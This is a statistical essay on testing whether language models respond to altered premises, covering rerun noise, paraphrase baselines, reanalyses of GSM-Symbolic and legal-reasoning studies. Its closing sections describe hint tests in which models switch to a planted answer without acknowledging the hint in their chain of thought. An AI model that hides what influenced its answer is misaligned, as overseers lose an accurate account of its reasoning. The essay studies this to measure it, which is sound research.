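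The gap between the thresholds excludes many doubtful cases, but the rule uses the observed shift and ignores its uncertainty. If the true rate fell from 65% to 35%, exactly 30 points, a sample of 30 responses per prompt would show a shift of at most 15 points about 11% of the time. The paper would then label a true claim false. Some of its "false" labels are therefore indeterminate. This matters less for scoring thousands of predictions, as the paper does, than it would for a verdict on one prompt.

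### Too few runs, or no settled answer

An indeterminate verdict often means only that the tester stopped too early. The item with 20 "no" answers to each prompt needs nine more runs per prompt to reach a determinate verdict, if the answers keep agreeing. If the true probabilities for the 12-and-9 item are 60% and 45%, about 170 runs per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

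The tester should fix the number of runs beforehand, or use a method designed for repeated checks. Someone who runs a significance test after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 runs and stops at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Pooling information across items can also resolve undecided comparisons, as it did for all three in *Knowing When to Stop*.

More runs can't settle the other kind of case, in which the model has no usual answer. Suppose the tester runs each prompt of the 12-and-9 item 1,000 times and gets 600 "no" answers to the original and 450 to the altered one. The fall is still 15 points, but the 95% interval now runs from about 11 to 19, so the item is clearly changed under the rule.

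The alteration lowered the rate of "no" answers from 60% to 45%. It would be misleading to say that the model changed its mind, because it had no settled answer to either prompt. Two single runs, one of each prompt, would differ 51% of the time, against 48% for two runs of the original prompt. More than a third of the differences between the two prompts would go from "yes" to "no", opposite to the effect. The result is still informative for a tester who wants to know whether the deadline decides the claim, because a model that applied the deadline would not answer "yes" to a late claim 40% of the time, as this one did with the original prompt.

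Twenty runs are often too few to tell an even split from a fairly clear preference. Twelve "no" answers out of 20 are compatible with a true probability of "no" anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Near ties are probably common enough to matter. In *Route-Verify-Vote*, the 16 runs were unanimous on 457 of 1,000 questions, but on another 90 the two most common answers were within two votes of each other.

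### What is lost by dropping unstable items

Testers can avoid much of this by removing items whose answers vary. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a model to predict how removing part of a prompt would affect another model's answer. They measured the real effects by running each prompt ten times with and without each part. So that the measurements would reflect the removed text rather than sampling noise, they kept only prompts that got the same answer in at least 70% of the original runs.

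The practice helps because stable items produce few false flips, and a tester can reach a verdict on them with tens of runs instead of hundreds. They are also the right items for testing whether a premise can overturn an answer that the model otherwise gives reliably.

But a screen of ten runs lets through many items with unstable answers. An item with a true 60/40 split has about a 44% chance of passing a 70% threshold. If "no" is the usual answer, items that pass with it will have given it in about 76% of the screening runs on average. Fresh runs of the altered prompt would return to their true rate of 60%, an apparent fall of 16 points, even if the alteration did nothing. This is regression to the mean again, and using separate runs for screening and measurement prevents it.

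Levy and colleagues use the same runs for both. They also score an effect as the proportional fall in the usual answer's frequency and set any rise to zero, so noise can push the score up but never below zero. For a prompt with a true 80/20 split, removing an irrelevant part would score about 0.09 on average, on their scale from 0 to 1. That is small compared with the effect of a part that decides the answer, but it could make the ranking of parts with weak effects less reliable.

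Screening out questions with inconsistent answers can also remove most of a test. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) had GPT-5.1 answer 200 questions about chemical simulations four times each, and 118 of them (59%) switched between right and wrong. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a vulnerability check gave the same result in all ten runs for 4 to 11 of 26 prompts, depending on the model and the version of the check. Requiring unanimous answers would leave less than half of either test to support a conclusion about the model.

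The items with indeterminate verdicts are not a random sample. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts. On the other 10, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The paper describes those 10 as the close calls that decide a model's rank on a leaderboard.

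Different models also tend to be unstable on the same items. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) ranked the least stable items for each of ten configurations of frontier models, using 425 document-based questions. On average, two lists of five had 19% of their items in common, about nine times the overlap expected by chance. The paper considers the objection that the models may only agree on which items are hard. That would make little difference to a tester deciding what to drop, since screening would remove the hard items either way.

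In some applications, the indeterminate cases matter most. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) tested setups based on Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43 video clips of children. Depending on the setup, between 16% and 37% of the clips changed label across repeated runs. According to the paper, the unstable clips were near the boundary between the two labels. A test of whether such a system responds to a child's sex would provide little information about borderline children if it dropped every clip with an unstable label.

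Dropping unstable items can also make a premise look weaker than it is, because the same change in the logits moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 0% or 100%. A change that lowers a probability from 50% to 38% would lower one of 95% only to 92%.

A tester can keep the benefit of screening and largely avoid this drawback by still running the unstable items, reporting how many verdicts were indeterminate, and giving the average shift with and without those items. If the two averages differ, the result for the stable items doesn't hold for the whole test.

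## Is repeating the identical prompt a sufficient control?

Repeating the identical prompt can show that an edit changed a model's answer distribution, but not that the model responded to the meaning of the edit. Suppose changing 40 days to 20 in the insurance claim lowers the rate of "no" answers from 80% to 60%, and the tester has run both prompts often enough to rule out chance. The edit changed the wording as well as the premise, and a change in wording alone, such as replacing "filed" with "submitted", might have shifted the rate just as much.

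### One premise, many wordings

Yang and colleagues take this objection from causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effects of causes. Epidemiologists estimating a treatment's effect often rely on an assumption called *treatment variation irrelevance*. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that, under this assumption, an exposure has the same effect on a person "regardless of how the individual came to be exposed". The assumption often fails. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting breastfeeding. Some mothers continue for three months and others stop sooner, and some supplement with other milk or use a bottle. Each version may affect the baby's weight differently, so "the effect of starting breastfeeding" is not a single quantity.

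A premise in a prompt can also be worded in many ways. A tester can change a patient's gender to female by writing "female", changing the pronouns or replacing "28M" with "28F", and a model may react differently to each. The tester wants to know the effect of gender but measures the effect of one wording, including any response to its vocabulary and grammar. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment.

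Yang and colleagues draw three possible remedies from VanderWeele and Hernán's *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2013). A researcher can define the treatment so narrowly that the remaining versions all have the same effect, try several versions and check that the effect is stable, or accept an average effect over the versions. They choose a form of averaging, checking whether the edit changes the answers more, on average, than a harmless rewording does.

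### A paraphrase of the same size

Their main control is a *paraphrase baseline*, which rewords the original prompt without changing its meaning and records how much the answers change. The paraphrase has to change about the same share of tokens as the altered premise does, because larger rewordings have larger effects, and a paraphrase that rewrote half the prompt would make the effect of a one-word alteration look small. As the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another.

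To match the sizes, they count the token edits needed to alter the premise, divide by the original's length, and have GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase with a similar share of edits. GPT-5.2 gets up to 50 attempts, with feedback after each. If no attempt comes within half a percentage point of the target, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed it. In one patient's 58-token question, swapping the gender changed one token. The matching paraphrase also changed one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of an ache as "somewhat intense".

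For each item $i$, let $d$ be the divergence between two answer distributions. Yang and colleagues calculate

$$\Delta_i = d(\text{original}_i, \text{altered}_i) - d(\text{original}_i, \text{paraphrase}_i)$$

and test whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is above zero. For the flip rate, which is a single figure for the whole set, they resample the items many times to see how much the difference between the two rates would vary.

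They compare the paraphrase to a placebo and accept that other controls may suit other tests. They also tried putting a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the prompt. Tests of hints can use a neutral phrase in place of the hint. They mainly argue that a tester needs some comparison of this kind.

### Gender and style in medical questions

Yang and colleagues first tried the comparison on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of the answers given by an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase result, the 14.9% would suggest that the model is quite sensitive to gender.

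A 70-billion-parameter version flipped less often, at 7.4% for the gender swap and 6.0% for the paraphrase, and the difference was just significant (p = 0.04). The two models' results are compatible, because the 95% interval for the smaller model's excess of 0.8 points, estimated from the p-values, runs from about −2 to +3 points and includes the larger model's excess of 1.4. Gender may therefore have had a small effect on both models, but one far smaller than the raw flip rates suggest.

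Yang and colleagues report no identical reruns for MedQA. The comparison with the gender swap doesn't need them, because a paraphrased run differs from the original in any random draws as well as in wording, so the paraphrase flip rate already includes rerun variation. But without reruns, we can't tell how much of the 14.1% was due to the wording and how much would have occurred anyway.

Their main experiment does include reruns. It uses MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions and health questions. A model decides, yes or no, whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as lab tests. The study that introduced the dataset had reported that changes of gender and style influenced models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues used four of its alterations:

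- swapping the patient's gender;
- removing all mention of gender;
- adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe" and "I think";
- adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamations.

Two Llama 3.1 models, three questions and four alterations gave 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the altered prompt's answers differed from the original's by more than rerun variation would explain, according to the permutation test on ten runs per prompt. Only 2 of those 14 were also significant against the paraphrase baseline, both for colourful language with the smaller model. The other 12 included every combination with uncertain phrases and two with a gender swap on the 70-billion-parameter model. A tester with only a rerun baseline would have reported that this model's decisions about home care and medical resources depended on the patient's gender.

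Yang and colleagues compared each cell with the paraphrase baseline on five measures, for a total of 120 tests. Five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing, all in two cells. The flip rate exceeded the baseline by at most 17 percentage points, on the question about managing at home.

The effect of colourful language remained when compared with paraphrases, but style edits can be too extensive for any paraphrase to match. The median colourful edit changed 53% of the tokens, and the largest made more than five times as many token edits as the original had tokens. When GPT-5.2 missed the target amount of change, its paraphrase changed too little, which biases the comparison towards finding an effect of style. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because half of the paraphrases matched to colourful edits reached at least 97% of their target.

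### How much does the fall from 14 cells to 2 prove?

The fall may overstate how much of the effect comes from wording, because the tests differ in more than their baseline. The rerun test compares ten sampled answers per prompt, while the paraphrase test uses next-token probabilities or the majority answer from three runs. The rerun test is also easier to pass. It only requires the altered and original answers to be distinguishable, whereas the paraphrase test requires the altered premise to have a larger effect on average than a paraphrase does. Yang and colleagues say all these differences contribute to the result but do not try to separate them.

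The analysis was lenient in one respect, because a cell counted as significant if any of the five measures was. No cell was significant on all five.

With only 100 cases, many of the 12 failures are probably best described as indeterminate. For uncertain phrases on the home-care question, one measure of the larger model's excess had a p-value of 0.016, which did not meet the corrected threshold of 0.004.

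The finding on gender is more robust than the one on style. Gender edits had no significant effect even when compared with adding the fixed sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Many style edits had a larger effect than adding that sentence, but they also changed far more tokens.

### Can the comparison detect a real effect?

A control that rejects almost every effect would be useless, so Yang and colleagues tested theirs on a change that had to alter the correct answer. They swapped the patient's gender again, but this time asked "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the larger model's in 96%, which were 84 and 96 points above the paraphrase baseline.

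The negative control was the same question with the patient made one year older. With the smaller model, this change had no significantly larger effect than the paraphrase on four of the five measures. The fifth had a p-value of 0.046, which is not surprising with five uncorrected tests. These controls cover only the extremes, though. Detecting an effect that flips nearly every answer is little evidence that the test could detect one that flips 5%.

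The experiment on biographies of professors and nurses is more informative, because it found a small effect. Here Yang and colleagues predicted the direction beforehand, expecting the models to associate men with the higher-status job. They fitted the regression

$$y^{\text{swapped}}_i - y^{\text{paraphrase}}_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y$ is the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse", $d_i$ is +1 for a biography changed to female and −1 for one changed to male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. If paraphrasing pushed every biography towards "professor" by the same amount, that push would count positively in one half of the data and negatively in the other, and so cancel.

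The fall of about 0.5 in the logit for Qwen3-32B comes from this regression. The estimate was similar for Qwen3-8B and on a separate set of 1,724 biographies, and it hardly changed when the baseline was a fixed sentence instead. On the separate set, Qwen3-8B's flip rate no longer showed a significant effect (p = 0.09).

### Same size does not mean same direction

Most of the paraphrase tests ignore the direction of a change, which matters for two other datasets that Yang and colleagues re-examined. In the pain treatment study, five demographic comparisons remained significant. For four of them, a paraphrase also significantly changed GPT-2 Large's probability of refusing treatment. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the apparent racial bias may largely be general sensitivity to the prompt.

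But two effects can both be significant and still differ in size or even direction. Their regression on the same data is better evidence. Changing the patient from a white to an Asian man had no detectable effect on the model's decision when measured against the paraphrase (p = 0.43), but it made refusal more likely when measured against a fixed sentence (p < 0.001). The conclusion therefore depends on which baseline is fairer.

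The other dataset, DiscrimEval, contains 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. Changing the person from a white 60-year-old man to a Black one raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% probability of "yes" to 73%. But none of the 14 demographic changes Yang and colleagues tested had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase on either Llama model. They note that the benchmark's original findings concerned Claude 2.0, so their results don't contradict those findings.

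These tests compare only the size of the shifts. Suppose paraphrasing raises the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while changing the race raises them by 1 in every scenario. The tests would find no difference between the two, although only the change of race would favour one group overall. Yang and colleagues say that their directional regression is harder to apply to this design, and they don't report the average direction of the paraphrase effects. Race could therefore still have a consistent effect.

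### Rerun variation and rewording in tool calls

In practice, a rerun baseline is nearly enough if rewording a prompt changes the answers only slightly more than rerunning it does. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, using 150 tasks in which a model must call the right software function with the right arguments. They tested two Llama models hosted by Groq and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, all at temperature zero.

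Over ten identical runs, the call switched between correct and incorrect at least once on one task (0.7%) for the smaller Llama model, three (2.0%) for the larger one and four (2.7%) for Gemini. Chen and colleagues then ran four reworded versions of every request, five times each. The versions collapsed the spacing, put labels around the request, or added a general instruction before or after it. Average accuracy hardly changed, but each model succeeded on different tasks depending on the wording. The researchers report that the typical paired deviation between two rewordings was 11 to 58 times that between reruns.

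Those ratios compare unlike quantities. The rerun figure is the standard deviation of the difference in the *average score* over all 150 tasks, where most changes on individual tasks cancel out. The rewording figure is the standard deviation of the differences on *individual tasks*. An appendix also gives the rerun deviations for individual tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. For outcomes scored 0 or 1, squaring the task-level deviation gives almost exactly the share of pairs that differ.

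| Model | Pairs that differ between identical runs | Pairs that differ between two rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

On this basis, rewording made a large difference for the smaller Llama model, a moderate one for Gemini and none for the larger Llama model. The large difference rests on a single task that varied between reruns. The audit still supports the objection, because identical reruns at temperature zero would have made two of the three models look more stable than they were. It does not show that rewording matters tens of times more than rerunning.

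Each prompt in the audit asked for one short, structured output, and Gemini used an average of only 189 reasoning tokens. With long chains of thought at ordinary temperatures, rerun variation would probably be larger and make up more of the total variation.

### Swapping a legal provision

In a study of legal reasoning, changing the premise had a clearly larger effect than rewording the question. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *CITED BUT NOT CONSULTED*, gave open models the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and asked whether those facts violated Article 8, which protects private and family life. They then kept the facts but replaced Article 8 with Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. As controls, they reworded the question without changing the article, or replaced the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing.

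The table shows how often the decision flipped. Each figure comes from at most 30 cases. The last column uses a separate sample of cases in which the Court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles.

| Model | Question reworded | Article 3 for Article 8 | Placeholder for Article 8 | Article 3 for Article 8, only one violated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 48.1% |
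| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 31.0% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 40.7% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

For all five models, swapping the article flipped more decisions than rewording the question did. The percentages imply about 57 flips in 142 comparisons for the swap and 24 in 145 for the rewording. Thirty cases are too few to establish the difference for most individual models, but the pooled difference is large. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the swap measures more than instability under rewording.

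They did not rerun identical prompts. They used one random seed throughout and say they haven't measured how much a different seed would change the rates. As with MedQA, the rewording rates of 13.8% to 23.3% may therefore reflect some rerun variation as well as sensitivity to wording. This doesn't weaken the comparison between the swap and the rewording.

For both Qwen models, the placeholder flipped more decisions than the real article did. If placeholders were the right control, a tester would conclude that those models did not respond specifically to Article 3. But a placeholder is a poor substitute for a neutral edit, because a model that finds a violation of Article 8 has good reason to find no violation of a provision that doesn't exist. Sadhu and colleagues call this confound unresolved.

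### When a paraphrase baseline is too strict

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that any paraphrase of a clinical description may change its meaning, and that any such change inflates the baseline. The altered premise then has to have a larger effect than a change in meaning, not just a change in wording.

Their own examples show how easily this happens. The one-word paraphrase of the patient's question changed the intensity of the ache, which is a clinical fact, but it was the control for a gender swap, which changed something that should have been irrelevant. A much longer paraphrase of the same question changed "Should I be worried?!" to "should I be worried or consider this urgent?", even though the models were deciding whether this patient needed medical care.

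Matching the number of tokens doesn't solve this, because tokens differ in how much they matter. The comparison works best if the altered premise and the paraphrase have equally large wording effects, so that any excess comes from the premise. Suppose instead that paraphrases typically shift a logit by 0.5, while the wording of a gender swap shifts it by only 0.1 and the gender itself by 0.45. If the two parts of the swap are independent, its typical total shift is

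$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.45^2} \approx 0.46$$

This is smaller than the paraphrase's shift, so the test would find no excess, although gender caused nearly all of the swap's effect.

A tester can reduce this problem by having people check the paraphrases for changes of meaning and by using several paraphrases per item, so that a single bad paraphrase affects the result less. Writing the premise itself in several ways also helps. The insurance claim could give the delay as 40 days, as ten days past the limit, or as two calendar dates. If all three versions shift the answers by a similar amount, the shift is unlikely to come from any one choice of words.

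A null result against a paraphrase control also doesn't show that a system is acceptable. If 15% of diagnoses change with the patient's gender and 14% change with a rewording, the model may have no particular gender bias, but its diagnoses are unreliable for everyone.

### Whether the answer moves in the right direction

When a changed premise should change the answer, it isn't enough for a model to flip more often than it does after a paraphrase. The last column of the legal table covers cases in which the Court found a violation of one article but not the other, so a model that judged both correctly would flip every time. Llama-3.1-8B flipped in 53.3% of those cases, well above its 23.3% for rewording, but it gave the same decision for both articles in nearly half of them. A flip can also be wrong, because a model could find a violation of only the wrong article. The share of cases in which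 both decisions were correct would be a more useful measure.

For the insurance claim, too, the tester should count flips towards the predicted answer. Using both late and timely claims as originals also cancels any wording effect that always favours "yes", as in the regression on biographies.

Even when the answer shifts in the expected direction, the result can mislead if the model has learned only that smaller numbers go with approval. To check for this, the tester can make the same edit where it shouldn't matter. Under a policy with a limit of 60 days, claims filed after 40 and 20 days are both on time, so the answer should stay "yes". This control matches the original edit token for token, which a paraphrase can't do. If the model is still less likely to answer "yes" at 40 days than at 20, it is responding to the number itself and not only to the deadline.

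When a premise shouldn't affect the answer, such as a patient's gender in most triage decisions, there is no correct direction for the answer to change, so comparing with a paraphrase is more useful. A tester who suspects a particular bias can still predict its direction in advance, as Yang and colleagues did with the biographies, and find a shift too small to show up in the flip rate.

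## What happened to published findings when a baseline was added?

The effect of swapping a legal provision was still there after comparison with a baseline, but most of the evidence for an effect of a patient's gender was not. Researchers have made similar checks on two better-known kinds of test. One changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to find out whether a model solves them or repeats its training data. The other puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's chain of thought mentions it.

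### Altered mathematics problems

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Its questions are public, so a model may have seen them during training. To avoid this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, and the model has to work out the number of balls. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models, all since superseded.

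Scores differed noticeably between the 50 sets, with a gap of more than 12 percentage points between the worst and best for Gemma2-9B. Most models also did better on the original questions than on the altered ones. Accuracy fell as questions gained more clauses, and fell much further when the added clause sounded relevant but wasn't. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

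Much of the later dispute concerns how results vary between versions of a question, which is different from how they vary between runs of one version. For one template, let $p_v$ be the probability that a model solves version $v$ on a single run, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all versions. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a single run on a randomly chosen version has a variance of

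$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_v) + \overline{p_v(1-p_v)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p_v)$ comes from differences between versions and the last term, an average over versions, from differences between runs. One run per version can't tell the two apart, which was also the problem with the witness puzzles that Steging and colleagues generated.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used greedy decoding, which should leave little variation between runs, for every model except OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Greedy decoding was not available for those two, and their answers to identical prompts changed. Their spread of scores therefore combines variation between runs with variation between versions of the questions, and the two can't be separated using the published figures.

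The spread gives a rough estimate of how often new names and numbers change whether an answer is right. Each set contains one version of every template, so if the templates vary independently, the variance of the scores is the sum of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ over the 100 templates. Two versions of a template give different results with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so doubling the variance and dividing by 100 gives the average rate of change. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which implies that about 18% of questions switched between right and wrong from one set to the next. GPT-4o's standard deviation was 1.9 points, which implies a rate of 7%.

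### How surprising was the spread, and how real was the fall?

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), a reanalysis, argues that the variation between sets was to be expected. If a model solves each question independently with probability $p$, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$, or 4.1 points at Gemma2-9B's average of 79%. The observed standard deviation was lower, at 3.0 points, probably because the questions differ in difficulty. The spread is surprising only if a model that can solve a problem should never make a mistake, for example in its arithmetic. In the reanalysis, two of the models became less accurate at plain addition as the numbers got longer.

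The same formula partly explains why scores became more variable as the questions got harder, since $p(1-p)$ grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. But with two added clauses, Phi-3.5-mini averaged 45% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, more than the 5-point maximum for independent results on 100 questions. The results within a set may have been correlated, or those sets may have contained fewer than 100 questions.

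Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the fall in accuracy with a one-sample t-test, which compares the mean of the 50 altered scores with the original score as if the original were exact. The mean of 50 scores is so precise that, for Gemma2-9B, a difference of less than one point would have been significant. But the original score comes from only one version of each question, so it is about as noisy as any single altered score.

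The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis instead used Fisher's exact test, which allows for noise in the scores on both the original and the altered questions. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. A combined test on seven models, the largest from each family, gave a p-value of 0.047, and one on the smallest gave 0.078. The reanalysis calls this weak evidence of a fall in performance.

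Two of the four significant results for individual models probably come from errors in the published table, which gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b exactly the same altered-question scores as their instruction-tuned versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7b scored 48% on both the original and altered questions, where the table shows a fall from 50% to 26%. Llama3-8b fell from 55% to 47%, where the table shows a rise from 61% to 75%. That leaves Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 as the models with a credible significant fall.

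Fisher's test is also too conservative here, because it treats the original and altered questions as unrelated samples, although both come from the same 100 templates. A comparison that uses this pairing would measure how unusual the original score is among the 50 altered ones. Gemma2-9B's original score of 87% is 2.6 standard deviations above its altered average of 79.1%, which would be unusual if the original questions were just another draw from the templates. The evidence of a fall is therefore stronger than Fisher's test suggests, but weaker than the t-test does.

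### The reply to the reanalysis

In a revised appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under the assumptions of the reanalysis. They reject those assumptions because they view reasoning differently. They argue that a model that truly understands a question should either solve the original and every version with new names or fail them all, rather than have an intermediate probability of solving it. They show that Gemma2-9B does not behave this way.

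They acknowledge that this is an idealisation and that people also make slips, though they think people make very few on simple arithmetic with a notepad. It is a fair standard of reliability, like the demand that a model used in law always reason correctly, but it doesn't show what causes the failures. Their analysis also sorts the questions by a single run of the original, so the model may have been close to getting some of the "solved" questions wrong.

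Under greedy decoding, variation between runs may well explain very few of the failures. A paraphrase baseline that keeps the original names would therefore be a more useful control than identical reruns, but neither side of the dispute reports one.

### A mixed model of 20 open models

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models and analysed the results question by question. For each language model, they fitted a mixed model in which the probability $p$ of a right answer follows

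$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_t + \beta_1 V$$

where $V$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, and $u_t$ is the difficulty of template $t$. Because every template has its own $u_t$, the estimate of $\beta_1$ compares altered versions with the original of the same question. To see how uncertain it was, they recalculated it 2,000 times on random resamples of the templates.

In this analysis, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the altered questions, compared with about one expected by chance. After a Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than a Bonferroni correction, only Phi-2's drop in accuracy, from 60% to 40%, remained significant.

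Długosz and colleagues go too far in concluding that the effect is "strikingly less prevalent" than the original study implied, because the results for the other 12 models are indeterminate. Even for Gemma-2-2b-it, which had one of the smallest falls in accuracy, the interval runs from roughly half the odds of a right answer to nearly double. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points over all 20. This suggests a modest general fall, though the evidence is weaker than 19 independent results would be, because the models all answered the same 100 original questions.

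They also tested whether larger numbers might explain the fall. For each question, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in its text. The toy problem scores 5.1 with its original numbers and 7.9 with 300 toys, 90 blocks, 60 animals and 50 rings. The altered questions had larger numbers overall. Once they included this measure in the mixed model, the fall was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

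After the correction for number size, Gemma-2b's fall in accuracy was no longer statistically significant (the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.08), but the estimated effect hardly changed. The odds of a right answer to an altered question were 0.42 times those for the original before the correction and 0.49 times after it. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size may explain much more of its fall.

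Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They found more three-digit answers in the altered questions but argued that the models could handle them. In Gemma2-9b-it's responses, 98.9% of the equations were correct on the original benchmark and 98.3% on the altered questions. If a question takes four equations, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points. That is a small part of the 7.9-point fall they reported for this model, but most of the 3.4-point fall that Długosz and colleagues measured.

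As a more direct check, Długosz and colleagues removed the arithmetic from the models' task by asking the eight significant models to write a short Python program for each question, which a computer then ran. In one prompt format, the program contained only brief comments alongside the code, while in the other it first listed the given quantities and the goal. The table shows how much accuracy on the altered questions differed from accuracy on the originals, in percentage points.

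| Model | Original prompt format | Simple program | Structured program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | −20.3 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | −8.5 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma-7b-it | −8.2 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-2b | −7.0 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | +3.9 | +1.6 |

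The average fall of 9.2 points disappears with simple programs and shrinks to 1.3 points with structured ones. Some of this reduction is probably regression to the mean, because this test included only models with a significant fall under the original format. A result with a p-value of 0.03 has only slightly better than an even chance of being significant again, even if the first estimate was exactly right.

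Phi-2's fall was far too large for that explanation. Długosz and colleagues infer that Phi-2 struggles with arithmetic on larger numbers but can mostly still set up the problem. But if Phi-2 had memorised worked solutions in ordinary language, asking for a program might have removed its advantage on the original questions as well as the need to do the arithmetic.

These drops therefore don't establish a general inability to reason. The altered questions were probably somewhat harder, on average, for the small open models. But among the stronger models, the original study found almost no change for GPT-4o (95.0% to 94.9%) and a slight rise for o1-mini.

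### The clause that shouldn't matter

The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis still found that accuracy fell significantly from the original questions for every model when irrelevant clauses were added. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the question adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The small kiwis still count, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted them. Accuracy was also lower than on altered questions with no such clause, falling from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini. Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

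A significance test can't show whether the added clause was irrelevant, though. Another question asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Both o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison, which Mirzadeh and colleagues count as an error. A person who assumed that every detail in a school problem is there for a reason might do the same. So some of the fall could come from a defensible reading of an unclear question.

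In another test, the prompt included eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question, none of which contained an irrelevant clause. This did not restore the accuracy of some models but helped certain weaker ones a lot. The experiment assumes that the added clause doesn't change the answer, and these solutions can't confirm that because they don't contain the clause. Rerunning the questions can't confirm it either. A tester could instead ask several people which clauses change the answer, then measure the drop in accuracy only on questions where they agree that the clause doesn't.

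### How a hint test works

A chain of thought is *faithful* if the reasoning it states produced the answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they often plant a hint and check whether the model mentions being influenced by it.

*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. One question was which culture was formerly known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, a model correctly answered Mississippian. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switched to Hohokam. For every such switch, a second model checked whether the chain of thought contained a statement that the hint had influenced the answer.

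DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, while DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base, did so in 7%. Reasoning models from two other developers had a similar advantage over their counterparts.

The faithfulness test assumes that the hint caused the model to change its answer. If the model would have switched to the hinted answer anyway on that run, its failure to mention the hint is not evidence of unfaithfulness. Chua and Evans therefore estimated how often answers change because of randomness or general sensitivity to the prompt, and found that this happens around 1% to 5% of the time. With hints, the reasoning models switched to the hinted answer around 10% to 30% of the time, although some hints had less effect on some models.

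### Correcting for chance switches

These rates allow a simple correction. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which the answer changes to the hinted option when the hint is present, and let $r$ be the share on which it would change to that option without the hint. If the hint never makes its own option less likely, about $r/s$ of the observed changes would have happened anyway. Let $a$ be the share of all changes in which the model acknowledges the hint. If it never does so after a chance change, the share of hint-caused changes that it acknowledges is

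$$\frac{a}{1-r/s}$$
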